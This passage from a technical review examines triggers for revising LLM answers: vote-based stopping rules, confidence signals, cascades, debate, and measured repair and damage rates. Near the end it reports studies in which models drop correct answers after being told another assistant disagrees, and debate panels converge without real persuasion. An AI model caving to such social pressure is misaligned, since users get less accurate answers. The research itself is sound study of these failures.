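Rules that guarantee a low error rate need many more samples. Mouzouni's rule, which limits the chance of choosing the wrong leader to 5% whenever the system stops, needs at least 53 samples even if they all match. Mouzouni concludes that the rule saves no samples at the usual sampling budgets. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) makes a similar point about another rule with a guarantee, and notes that adaptive-consistency and similar rules give up some of the guarantee for better results in practice.

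The number of samples needed to settle a vote grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers, so halving the gap requires about four times as many, according to work summarised in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026). *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) reduces the number of samples by using prior information about how votes tend to divide. *BARS* (2026) instead lets the system refuse to answer when its budget is too small to separate the top two.

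### Deciding from one path

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Sample*, try to avoid the extra samples. Their system writes one full path, and a small neural network estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If the estimate is high enough, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it draws more paths and takes a vote.

After each sentence in the path, the network receives the model's probabilities for the answer options, the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and simple features of the text, such as the number of hedging words. Xiong and colleagues trained one network per model on medical exam questions, then used it on three other multiple-choice sets, changing only the threshold.

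On average, the system used 71.7% fewer tokens than a vote over ten paths, and its accuracy was 0.41 percentage points lower, which is within the margin of error. Compared with a vote that stops once enough paths agree, it used 36.6% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 0.31 points lower. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and the tests covered only multiple-choice questions. The best threshold ranged from 0.20 on math questions to 0.80 on a general-knowledge set, so setting it for each new kind of question requires labelled examples.

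These results compare the method with voting, not with revision. If the network accepts a wrong answer that voting would also have returned, accuracy does not change. But revision might have corrected that answer, so skipping sampling could reduce accuracy more in a system that searches for new facts when agreement is low.

### Comparing the rationales

Sampled paths can reach the same answer through conflicting reasoning. In one R2PE example, GPT-4 was asked for the nationality of the actor who plays a Russian hostage taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*, and it answered "American" four times and "Canadian" once. The correct answer is Canadian, so a 3-of-5 rule would accept a wrong answer. The rationales named different actors, but counting votes doesn't detect this warning sign.

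Xu and colleagues designed the process discernibility score (PDS) to catch such conflicts. It uses a separate model that estimates the probability that one sentence entails another, or contradicts it:

1. To compare one response with another, the system takes each sentence of the second response and finds the sentence of the first that supports it best. Support is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction.
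2. The lowest of these values becomes the score for the pair, so a single unsupported or contradicted sentence is enough to lower it.
3. The system averages the scores over all pairs, in both directions. The result, *S*, lies between −1 and 1.
4. It rescales the vote count to the same range and averages the two. For *k* matching votes out of *n*, PDS = ½ [(2*k* − *n*)/*n* + *S*].

For numbers and free text, the system treats the answer as wrong if PDS is below 0. With five paths, an answer with four votes fails if *S* is below −0.6, and one with three votes fails if *S* is below −0.2. An answer with two votes can pass if *S* is above 0.2. A unanimous answer always passes, because the vote term is 1 and *S* cannot fall below −1, so PDS cannot detect a self-consistent error at this threshold.

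Yes/no and multiple-choice questions need a stricter rule. With two options and five readable answers, one option always gets at least three votes, so a 3-of-5 rule never triggers a revision. For these questions and for Fever, Xu and colleagues required all five votes to match when using the vote count alone. They also raised the PDS threshold to 0.4, which even unanimous answers can fail to meet.

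Xu and colleagues compared PDS with the vote count on 45 subsets of R2PE, each with one dataset and one model. Recall, the share of wrong answers that the method flags, rose by 15.7 points on average. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, fell by 5.7 points. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose by 5.1 points. On a measure that covers all thresholds, the gain was about 3 points, so part of the F1 gain probably comes from the choice of thresholds. They also changed the PDS threshold for two subsets where PDS would otherwise have done slightly worse than the vote count, but this adds only about 0.1 points to the average.

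The effect on revision varies by task. The counts below follow from the F1 and recall figures for text-davinci-003, the model Zhao and colleagues used.

| Dataset and method | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, vote count | 131 | 12 | 86 |
| HotpotQA, PDS | 180 | 23 | 37 |
| GSM8K, vote count | 300 | 91 | 210 |
| GSM8K, PDS | 413 | 269 | 97 |

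On HotpotQA, PDS flagged 49 more wrong answers and only 11 more right ones. On GSM8K, it flagged 113 more wrong answers but also 178 more right ones, so it would help there only if revision rarely made a correct answer wrong.

The HotpotQA figures also help to check Verify-and-Edit, since Xu and colleagues used the same model, number of paths and temperature. The vote count missed 86 of 217 wrong answers (40%), close to the rough estimate from Zhao and colleagues' results. More than half of the 165 answers it accepted were wrong by exact match.

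Xu and colleagues then replaced the vote count in Verify-and-Edit with PDS, using GPT-4. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on HotpotQA, about nine questions out of 308, and by 2.8 points on 2WikiMultihop. The system searched the datasets' own paragraphs, and the extra edits might do more harm with an ordinary web search.

Rationales can also conflict when the answer is right. Xu and colleagues examined 53 correct HotpotQA answers from GPT-4 that PDS flagged but vote counting did not. In 14 cases, the paths contradicted each other but still reached the right answer, and in another 14, some paths added correct details that others left out. Seven used different valid solutions, and in the other 18, the entailment model made a mistake. The total of 53 is doubtful, because the precision and recall for these answers imply that PDS flagged only 13 correct ones. The examples still show how such a score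 can cause unnecessary edits.

### Newer scores

Two methods from 2026 use the reasoning behind sampled answers to choose among them. In one, Marina and colleagues train a ranking model on five features of each answer, including how many votes it received, how well each step fits with the rest of its path, and how many intermediate steps its paths share. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ranking model did better with 18 samples than a plain vote did with 99. The gains were smaller on math.

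The effect of shared reasoning on an answer's score depended on the task. On HotpotQA, the ranking model lowered the score of a popular answer if its paths had little reasoning in common, which Marina and colleagues interpret as agreement by coincidence. On math problems, it gave higher scores to answers reached in independent ways. A fixed rule that rewards similar rationales may therefore work for factual questions but not for math.

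In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off the last quarter of each reasoning path, have the model write a new ending, and check whether it reaches the same answer. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was tested on hard science problems, the new ending reached the same answer 66% of the time if the original answer was correct and 22% if it was wrong. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test set, although for one smaller model the difference was only 45% to 37.5%.

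They give more weight in the vote to answers that come back. With only two possible answers, the right one wins in the long run if its share of the initial samples exceeds *r*_W/(*r*_C + *r*_W), where *r*_C and *r*_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With rates of 66% and 22%, a share just above 25% is enough, whereas a plain vote needs more than 50%. In 15 of the 20 combinations, whether an answer came back was better at separating right paths from wrong ones than any other signal they tested, including those based on token probabilities, which were often close to chance on the harder sets.

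Both methods compare answers to the same question, whereas a trigger has to decide which questions need revision. Iwase and colleagues measure how well their signal separates paths only on questions where the first samples included both right and wrong answers. Their results therefore do not show whether the signal can distinguish questions the model always gets right from those it always gets wrong.

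## Ways to revise once the trigger fires

When the samples disagree, a system can look up facts, have the model check its own work, show it the competing answers, pass the question to another model, or start a debate. These methods differ mainly in what new information they add.

| Operation | New information | What the system revises |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Text from outside the model | Usually one rationale |
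| Second look | None | One path or all of them |
| Rival answers | The other samples' answers and reasons | Usually every path |
| Another model | Whatever that model knows | Nothing, because the other model starts afresh |
| Debate | Answers and objections from other models or other runs | One participant's answer or everyone's |

Only retrieval, which Verify-and-Edit uses, can supply a fact that none of the models has learned. The other operations can help only if some model could have found the answer but failed to the first time.

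### A second look with no new information

The simplest revision is to ask the model to check its answer. This gives the model no new facts, but another attempt can catch an arithmetic slip or a skipped step if the model has enough room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens to reply, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points after accounting for the right answers it abandoned. A system that limits the model to a short reply to save money may lose this benefit.

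In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) revise every path and then vote. The model samples eight paths for a math problem. In each of four rounds, it continues or rewrites each path, critiques the result, and rewrites the path again using the critique. This adds 96 model calls to the original eight, and the system makes them on every question because it has no trigger.

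Revision raised average accuracy over five math sets for all four models, compared with a vote over the eight original paths. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained the most, going from 13.2% to 25.7%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 39.0% to 44.6%. On one of the sets, MATH500, the small model scored 29.4% with the vote and 58.0% with revision. It still scored 55.6% without the critiques, so most of the gain came from rewriting. Bilal and colleagues did not compare their method with a vote that used the same amount of computation, which would have allowed far more than eight samples.

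Individual corrections were unreliable. For some models and rounds, the correction step changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though the vote kept many of these errors out of the final answer. In a geometry problem whose answer is 28°, one path had the right answer in the second and third rounds but lost it in the fourth. Another path had the right answer all along, but a critique of its reasoning relied on a right angle that the problem does not mention. Five of the eight paths still ended at 28°, so the vote was correct, but a system that revised only one path would have no vote to offset a bad correction.

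The system in *Derailer-Rerailer* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) draws a few samples and accepts the answer only if they all match. Any disagreement triggers a revision, in which the system builds a new line of reasoning one step at a time. The model proposes two versions of the next step and compares them twice, swapping their order the second time. If both comparisons favour the same version, the system keeps it. If they conflict, it continues with both and later picks the path whose steps scored highest.

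With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary vote scored 79.8%, rebuilding the reasoning on every question scored 80.0%, and rebuilding it only when the samples disagreed scored 82.1%. The other two models showed the same pattern. If the difference between the two rebuilding methods is real, rebuilding must have broken more answers than it fixed on questions where the samples agreed.

The reduction in tokens that Wan and colleagues report is harder to believe. Rebuilding on every question took 1,458 tokens per question, and about half the questions failed the agreement check. Rebuilding only those should take around 729 tokens per question, averaged over all questions, yet the reported total is 592, including the samples.

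Wan and colleagues deliberately leave consistent wrong answers unrevised, arguing that more computation cannot make up for knowledge or abilities the model lacks. That is a sensible reason not to have the model reconsider its answer, but it applies less to retrieval, which might supply the missing fact.

### Showing the model the rival answers

A plain second look ignores something the system already has, namely the other answers and the reasons for them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, use this material in a method called PACER:

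1. The system starts 256 paths. It discards most of them, using the token probabilities to judge where the model is unsure, and keeps about 30 complete paths.
2. It groups these paths by answer and writes a summary. The summary lists the leading answers, the weight of support for each, and an excerpt from the most confident path behind each one.
3. For every path, the model receives the question, the path and the summary, and then keeps or changes its answer.
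4. The system takes a weighted vote over the new answers. Each path keeps the weight it had before the review.

In one example, a contest problem asks for the sum of three values of *k* that give a function exactly two minimum points. The model first answered 188, the sum of three numbers in the formula. The review showed that those values gave three minimum points instead of two, and the model changed its answer to 240.

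Zhang and colleagues tested PACER on three contests of 30 problems each. With GPT-OSS-120B, PACER solved 84 of the 90 problems. A weighted vote over the same paths without the review solved 78, and a plain vote over 256 full paths solved 79. With a DeepSeek model, the three methods solved 79, 77 and 73 problems, respectively. The review therefore raised the number solved by six with GPT-OSS-120B and by two with the DeepSeek model.

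It is unclear how much of this gain came from the rival answers. Zhang and colleagues compared reviews with and without the summary, and report that the summary cut token use by roughly 17% to 28% while maintaining accuracy. The summary may therefore have shortened the review without making it more accurate.

PACER also has no trigger, and it may not work well with one. In their analysis, Zhang and colleagues assume that the review helps most reliably when one answer has a clear lead, because the summary then points the minority paths towards it. A consistency trigger would start the review only when no answer has a clear lead. The published scores cover all questions together, so they do not show how well the review works when answers are evenly split.

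### Passing the question to another model

*Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used agreement among GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to decide which questions to send to GPT-4, which then cost 30 times as much per output token. GPT-3.5-turbo answered each question 20 times. If agreement was below the threshold, GPT-4 answered the question three times and the system took a vote. GPT-4 received only the question, so GPT-3.5-turbo's reasoning couldn't influence its answers.

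The best versions asked the cheaper model to reason in two ways. For some samples it wrote out its steps in words, and for others it wrote a short program, which the system ran to get the answer. The two methods tended to agree on easy questions and differ on hard ones, so agreement between them was better evidence than agreement between samples from one prompt. One version accepted an answer only if the most common answer from the written reasoning matched the most common answer from the programs, so it needed no threshold.

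Over six sets of reasoning questions, these versions averaged about 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for using GPT-4 on every question, at 40% of the cost. Yue and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6 usually gave a good balance between accuracy and cost. Higher thresholds mostly sent easy questions to GPT-4 because a few sampled answers differed from the rest.

The cascade was designed to save money, and it would add little accuracy for a builder who can afford to use the stronger model for every question. The cheaper model is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong, so the cascade can occasionally do better than the stronger model alone. On a set of causal reasoning questions, the cascade scored 88.5% and GPT-4 scored 87.1%. But handing a question to the stronger model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

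### A 2-2-1 split worked two ways

In the earlier example, two sampled paths gave Michelle Obama as the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961, two gave Jacqueline Kennedy and one gave Hillary Clinton.

Suppose the system shows the model the rival answers, as in PACER, but gives each path's vote equal weight. The summary lists the three names with two, two and one votes. Beside each name is an excerpt with the claim that Obama, Kennedy or Clinton was born on that date. The model then reviews each of the five paths with this summary in the prompt.

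The votes are tied, so the model has to judge which birth date is right. If it recalls during the two Kennedy reviews that Kennedy was born in 1917, and switches both paths to Michelle Obama, she has at least four of the five votes. But if the Kennedy excerpt leads the model to switch one of the Obama paths to Jacqueline Kennedy during review, and nothing else changes, Kennedy wins 3-1-1. The system would then return a wrong answer with enough agreement to pass the original threshold. In both cases, the system makes ten calls, five to sample and five to review.

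Suppose instead that the system passes the question to a stronger model, which answers three times without seeing any of the five paths. If at least two of its answers are Michelle Obama, the system returns that name. The two Kennedy paths can't mislead the stronger model, but it can't use the two correct rationales either. This takes eight calls, three of them at the stronger model's higher price. The method fails if the stronger model usually gets the birth date wrong too.

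### Debate that starts only when needed

In a debate, several models, or several runs of one model, answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The computation required grows quickly because each participant reads what the others wrote. Some systems therefore start a debate only when there is a sign that an answer may be wrong.

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with one answer each from two different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. If the answers match, the system accepts them. If not, the models criticise each other's reasoning for a few rounds until they agree. If they keep swapping answers, or if neither changes its answer for two rounds in a row, the system ends the debate early and asks five more agents to vote, some working from the question alone and others from a summary of the debate.

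On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, most questions never reached the debate:

| Stage that settled the question | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two answers matched | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Wider vote | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

Overall accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 82.0% for a version that stopped after the first stage. Since the later stages affect only the disputed questions, accuracy on those must have risen from about 41% to about 63%. When Liu and colleagues let the process continue even when the models' answers matched, accuracy was almost the same (86.4%) at twice the cost. Nearly half of the system's remaining errors were wrong answers that both models gave at the start.

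Accuracy fell to 82.8% when both agents used the same model. The initial check is therefore not quite the same as sampling one model several times, and its results may not carry over to a trigger that relies on such sampling.

Answers that the models agreed on after debating were right far less often than answers that matched from the start. This is partly because the debated questions were harder, but debate can also produce agreement without much persuasion. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a panel of seven AI judges that at first gave a unanimous verdict on only 25% of items. After one round in which each judge saw the other six verdicts and short excerpts of the reasoning, disagreement almost disappeared. Most of this convergence came from judging a second time and from seeing the other verdicts. The full debate produced only 4.3 percentage points more convergence than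 showing the verdicts alone.

A system that uses agreement as a sign of correctness should therefore measure it before the participants see each other's answers. A 5-0 vote after a PACER review is likewise weaker evidence than five independent samples that match.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities, rather than disagreement between runs, to decide when to start a debate. One run of the model, the leader, answers first. If any token in its final answer had a low probability, or if the model spread its probability over many alternatives, a second run with a different prompt criticises the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, the system can add further runs one at a time, but only the leader's answer changes.

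On MATH-500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote over seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate on every question | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Debate when the leader is unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The method beats voting by only four questions out of 500, so its main advantage is its lower cost. With GPT-4.1-mini, all four methods scored between 73.0% and 74.2%.

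Yoa and colleagues use two earlier theoretical results to explain when debate should help. The first is that participants who give equal weight to everyone's answers are, on average, no closer to the truth after debating. The second is that debate can raise accuracy if at least one participant starts with a sound answer, because the others can build on it. Debate should therefore be more likely to help a 2-2-1 split that includes the right answer than one in which every answer is wrong, but the system cannot distinguish the two from the votes. Yoa and colleagues also prove that their own method improves accuracy, but their proof assumes most of what it needs to establish, namely that seeing a correct answer makes the leader more likely to be right.

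### Confidence within a single path

Other systems also look for signs of uncertainty in a single path, but have the same model revise its own work. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) tracks the model's confidence in its tokens, averaged over a moving window. When the average drops below a threshold, the system stops the path and asks the model to review what it has written so far. The system adds the correction to the path, and the model continues from there. In one contest problem about coloured chips on a grid, the model kept reconsidering whether some rows could stay empty. When asked to review its work, it concluded that every row and column needed a colour, then went on to count the possibilities.

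Zeng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, with 32 paths per problem. A plain vote solved 21 problems, discarding low-confidence paths solved 22, restarting them from the last sentence solved 23, and reviewing them solved 25. Interrupted paths reached the right answer 66% of the time after a review and 35% of the time after a restart, which is some evidence that a review adds something beyond a fresh attempt.

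The system uses the first 16 paths for each problem to set a threshold that about one in ten of them falls below. It should therefore interrupt only about two of the next 16. This seems too few to explain four more solved problems, so chance may have played a part.

*CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) waits until the path is complete, then averages the model's confidence within each of 16 successive stretches. A small neural network, the controller, uses these averages to choose whether to accept the answer, have the model recheck its reasoning, or have it try a different approach. For a recheck, the model gets roughly the last 800 tokens of its previous attempt and short summaries of earlier ones. The process repeats until the controller accepts an answer or the system reaches 20 attempts. On average, the system made 2.7 attempts.

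CoRefine was more accurate than a vote over 20 paths in five of twelve combinations of model and contest, less accurate in five and equal in two, and it used 32% to 95% fewer tokens. In a branching version with several paths, most of the controller's votes were to stop on 94 of 120 problems, and 87 of those 94 answers (92.6%) were right. The 120 problems seem to include those that supplied the controller's training data, so 92.6% may be too high.

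Jin and colleagues also found that wrong paths began with slightly higher confidence than right ones and fell below them only later. A trigger that checks the path as the model writes it, as in Reflective Confidence, could therefore miss an early mistake and fire only after the mistake has affected later steps.

Low confidence within a path and disagreement among answers can point to different problems. A model may have low confidence in its wording and still reach the same answer every time, or it may write five fluent, confident paths that end in five different answers. Measuring confidence takes only one path and can show roughly where the trouble began, whereas a split vote shows only that the paths ended in different places. But a single path provides no rival answers for the model to consider, and measuring confidence requires access to token probabilities.

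Anyone who builds such a trigger should check whether a higher score means more or less confidence. All three methods that use the whole path average the log probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very low log probabilities, which pull the average down. With two tokens at 99% and 1%, the average is −2.3, and with two at 50% it is −0.7. Jin and colleagues therefore reverse the sign to get a confidence score. Zeng and colleagues describe the average itself as confidence, and Zhang and colleagues describe the reversed score as uncertainty. Taken literally, both definitions would flag the passages where the model was most confident. The weights in PACER's published formula are also negative, so summing them would tend to rank the answer with the most paths last.

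### Which rationale to revise

When a single path triggers revision, the system revises that path. After a split vote, there are several paths it could revise, and the systems above handle them differently. Verify-and-Edit edits one rationale behind the plurality answer, so in a 2-2-1 split the tie-breaking rule determines whether it starts from a right or wrong answer. This may matter little with retrieval, because the search can lead to the right answer from either starting point. It matters more when the model rechecks its answer using only its earlier reasoning.

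PACER and Refining Over Resampling revise every path and vote again, so they don't have to choose which path to revise. One bad revision then affects only one vote, but the compute needed rises with the number of paths. Revising one rationale for each distinct answer would take less compute, with three revisions for a 2-2-1 split instead of five. The system would then need a way to choose among the results, since each answer would have only one vote unless some revisions changed it.

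The answer cascade and Derailer-Rerailer discard all the sampled rationales and start again. This prevents mistakes in earlier paths from carrying over, but it also loses any correct steps. Starting again makes most sense when the paths disagree from the first step, as in the birth date example. If the paths share most of their reasoning and differ only in the final arithmetic, a targeted correction requires less computation.

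### Running a revision and accepting its result

The trigger determines whether to run a revision. A system can also decide afterwards whether the new answer should replace the old one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) treats these as separate decisions. The second can prevent harmful edits, but only the first can save the compute used for revision, because the system must generate both answers before it can compare them.

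In the earlier hypothetical set of 100 questions, the system revised 40 answers, repairing six and spoiling two, which raised the total correct from 70 to 74. If an acceptance check blocked both harmful revisions and, by mistake, one of the repairs, the total would be 75, but the system would still run 40 revisions. If a stricter trigger instead sent half as many right answers and half as many wrong answers to revision, the system would run 20 revisions. At the same repair and damage rates, it would repair three answers and spoil one, for a total of 72.

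Deciding whether to revise is harder than spotting a likely error, because the model cannot fix some errors. If five samples give five different answers, whichever one is chosen is probably wrong. But the model may be unable to solve the problem at all, and then revision will probably replace one wrong answer with another. A good trigger would need to predict whether revision will help, and agreement measures this only indirectly.

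*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reports a case where choosing when to revise made little difference. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% at first, 43.0% when it revised every answer and 43.6% when the system chose which answers to revise. The first score is surprisingly low, since the same model solved 46.4% of the harder MATH500 problems in one attempt when Bilal and colleagues tested it. The second pass may mainly have given the model a chance to reason properly, in which case revising every answer would be expected to raise the score substantially.

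Many systems don't separately check whether to accept a revised answer. Verify-and-Edit always returns the new answer, and CoRefine returns the latest one even if it runs out of attempts. A simple check could be to run the revision twice and replace the original answer only if both runs give the same new one, though this doubles the compute needed for revision.

Letting a model decide whether to overturn the majority is risky. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites a 2026 experiment in which a model made this decision after reading the full debate record. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A separately trained rule, designed to overturn the majority less readily, avoided this harm.

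## How often revision repairs and damages answers

The same revision method can help a weak model and hurt a strong one, because the strong model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to damage.

### The break-even condition

By the earlier formula, revision changes the number of right answers by *r* × *W* − *d* × *C*, where *r* is the repair rate, *d* is the damage rate, and *W* and *C* are the numbers of wrong and right answers revised. If a system revises all *N* answers from a model with accuracy *a*, then *W* = (1 − *a*)*N* and *C* = *aN*. Dividing by *N* gives

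accuracy change = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *d*.

The equation is exact for any set of questions where an evaluator has scored each answer before and after revision. Accuracy rises when (1 − *a*) × *r* is larger than *a* × *d*, which is the same as

*r*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

At 90% accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the repair rate must be more than nine times the damage rate for revision to raise accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, and Liu and Meng (2026) separately derive the same condition. The table applies it to a hypothetical method that repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 5% of right ones, a ratio of 6.

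| Initial accuracy | Ratio needed to break even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +12.50 |
| 75% | 3 | +3.75 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.50 |
| 95% | 19 | −3.25 |

At 95% accuracy, a damage rate above 1/19 (5.3%) guarantees a loss, because even repairing every error would not make up for it.

The hypothetical method leaves accuracy unchanged at *r*/(*r* + *d*), or about 86%. If the system revises repeatedly at the same two rates, accuracy moves towards that figure wherever it starts, so a model that began at 95% would get worse with every round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes such a limit. In its tests, accuracy ended far higher when the system prevented all damage than when the model revised unaided.

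A trigger makes revision more likely to help by lowering *a*. The condition then applies only to the answers sent for revision, which should be right less often than the full set, especially when agreement is low.

The repair and damage rates also depend on the questions and on the information in the prompt when the model revises. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but damaged 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and damaged 10 of its 173 right ones, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

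In the same experiment, rates measured on one mix of problems were less accurate for predicting results on another. When Reitich used Mistral's average rates to predict accuracy on problems of a single level of complexity, the predictions were off by about 7 points on average, compared with less than 1 point on the original mix. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to about 4 points. A trigger also changes the mix of problems, which is another reason to measure the rates only on the answers it sends to revision.

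### The 2023 result on unaided revision

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could improve their answers with no outside help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in the prompt. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this kind of procedure, but their systems used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right, which made damage impossible. Without the key, accuracy fell:

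| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After one round | After two | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After one round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its wrong options often look plausible, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the models to review their answers pushed them towards choosing a different option.

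With the answer key, the same procedure raised GPT-3.5 to 84.3% and GPT-4 to 97.5% on GSM8K. So the models could fix some of their errors but could not tell which answers needed fixing.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K questions, so its first score means it got 191 right and nine wrong. After one round of revision, 183 were right. Reitich points out that these totals are consistent with any repair rate. Revision may have repaired none of the nine errors and damaged eight right answers, or repaired all nine and damaged 17. The run with the answer key is more informative because its net gain of four must come from exactly four repairs. If unaided revision also repaired four, it could have damaged at most four of the 191 right answers, about 2%, without lowering accuracy.

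Huang and colleagues tested models that are now old, but they also identified two problems with how researchers test revision that still matter. The first is a weak initial prompt. In one earlier study, models had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the initial prompt did not make clear that every word was required. Self-correction raised the share of words used from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the initial prompt, the first attempt used 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

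The other problem is unequal computation. On GSM8K, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses, and a plain vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

### Twenty-nine open models on three benchmarks

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tests unaided revision much more broadly, using 29 open-weight models with up to 123 billion parameters. The benchmarks are GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). When revising, each model saw the question, its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider, but no new evidence.

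Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. That is 39 of 82 combinations, or nearly half. For six combinations, the study gives counts of repaired and damaged answers, from which the ratios below follow:

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
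| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 12.0 | 2.0 | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 7.8 | 1.8 | +7.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

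The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one damaged a far smaller share of its right answers. Yet the larger model lost accuracy and the smaller one gained 25.5 points, because the smaller one started with so few right answers to lose. It repaired 381 wrong answers and damaged 44 of its 230 right ones. At the same repair and damage rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy if it had started above about 65%.

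Llama-3.1-8B's gain probably came largely from its weak first answers, and other models may have had the same problem. On GSM8K, 18 of the 28 models scored below 50% on their first answers. Some versions of the prompt asked directly for a final answer, and the study describes the settings of only one run of a non-reasoning model, which had a limit of 256 tokens. The gain should be smaller when the first answers already come from proper reasoning.

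Some of the losses also look artificial. Devstral-2-123B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, far below what guessing would achieve on yes/no questions. The study counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so a formatting failure could explain much of this drop. A system that revises answers has to parse the revised answer as reliably as the first, or it will lose correct answers by misreading them.

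Net changes in score can also hide how many answers the model repaired and damaged. Olmo-3-7B scored 533 out of 1,319 on GSM8K both before and after revision because the system kept every original answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had only four fewer correct answers after revision on the same benchmark, but it had repaired 27 answers and damaged 31.

### The wording of the request and the views of others

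The study also compared five instructions on BoolQ, using 11 models and the same first answers each time. One neutrally asked the model to double-check, two pressed it to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch if its reasoning had any weakness. On average, all five lowered accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch damaged more additional answers than it repaired.

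The prompt's wording also affected accuracy in Huang and colleagues' tests. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. None of the wordings they tried improved accuracy, so a better prompt may limit the damage without making unaided revision worthwhile.

Adding another model's work to the prompt can do more harm than wording the request poorly. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 when it saw only its own program and 100 when it also saw material from a Mistral model. The experiment included no failing programs, so it does not show whether the extra material would have helped the model repair any.

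Models can abandon a correct answer when told only that another assistant disagrees. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models yes/no questions with evidence from medicine, science and law, then told them that another assistant had reached the opposite answer, without giving any reasons. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the prompt described it as a specialist.

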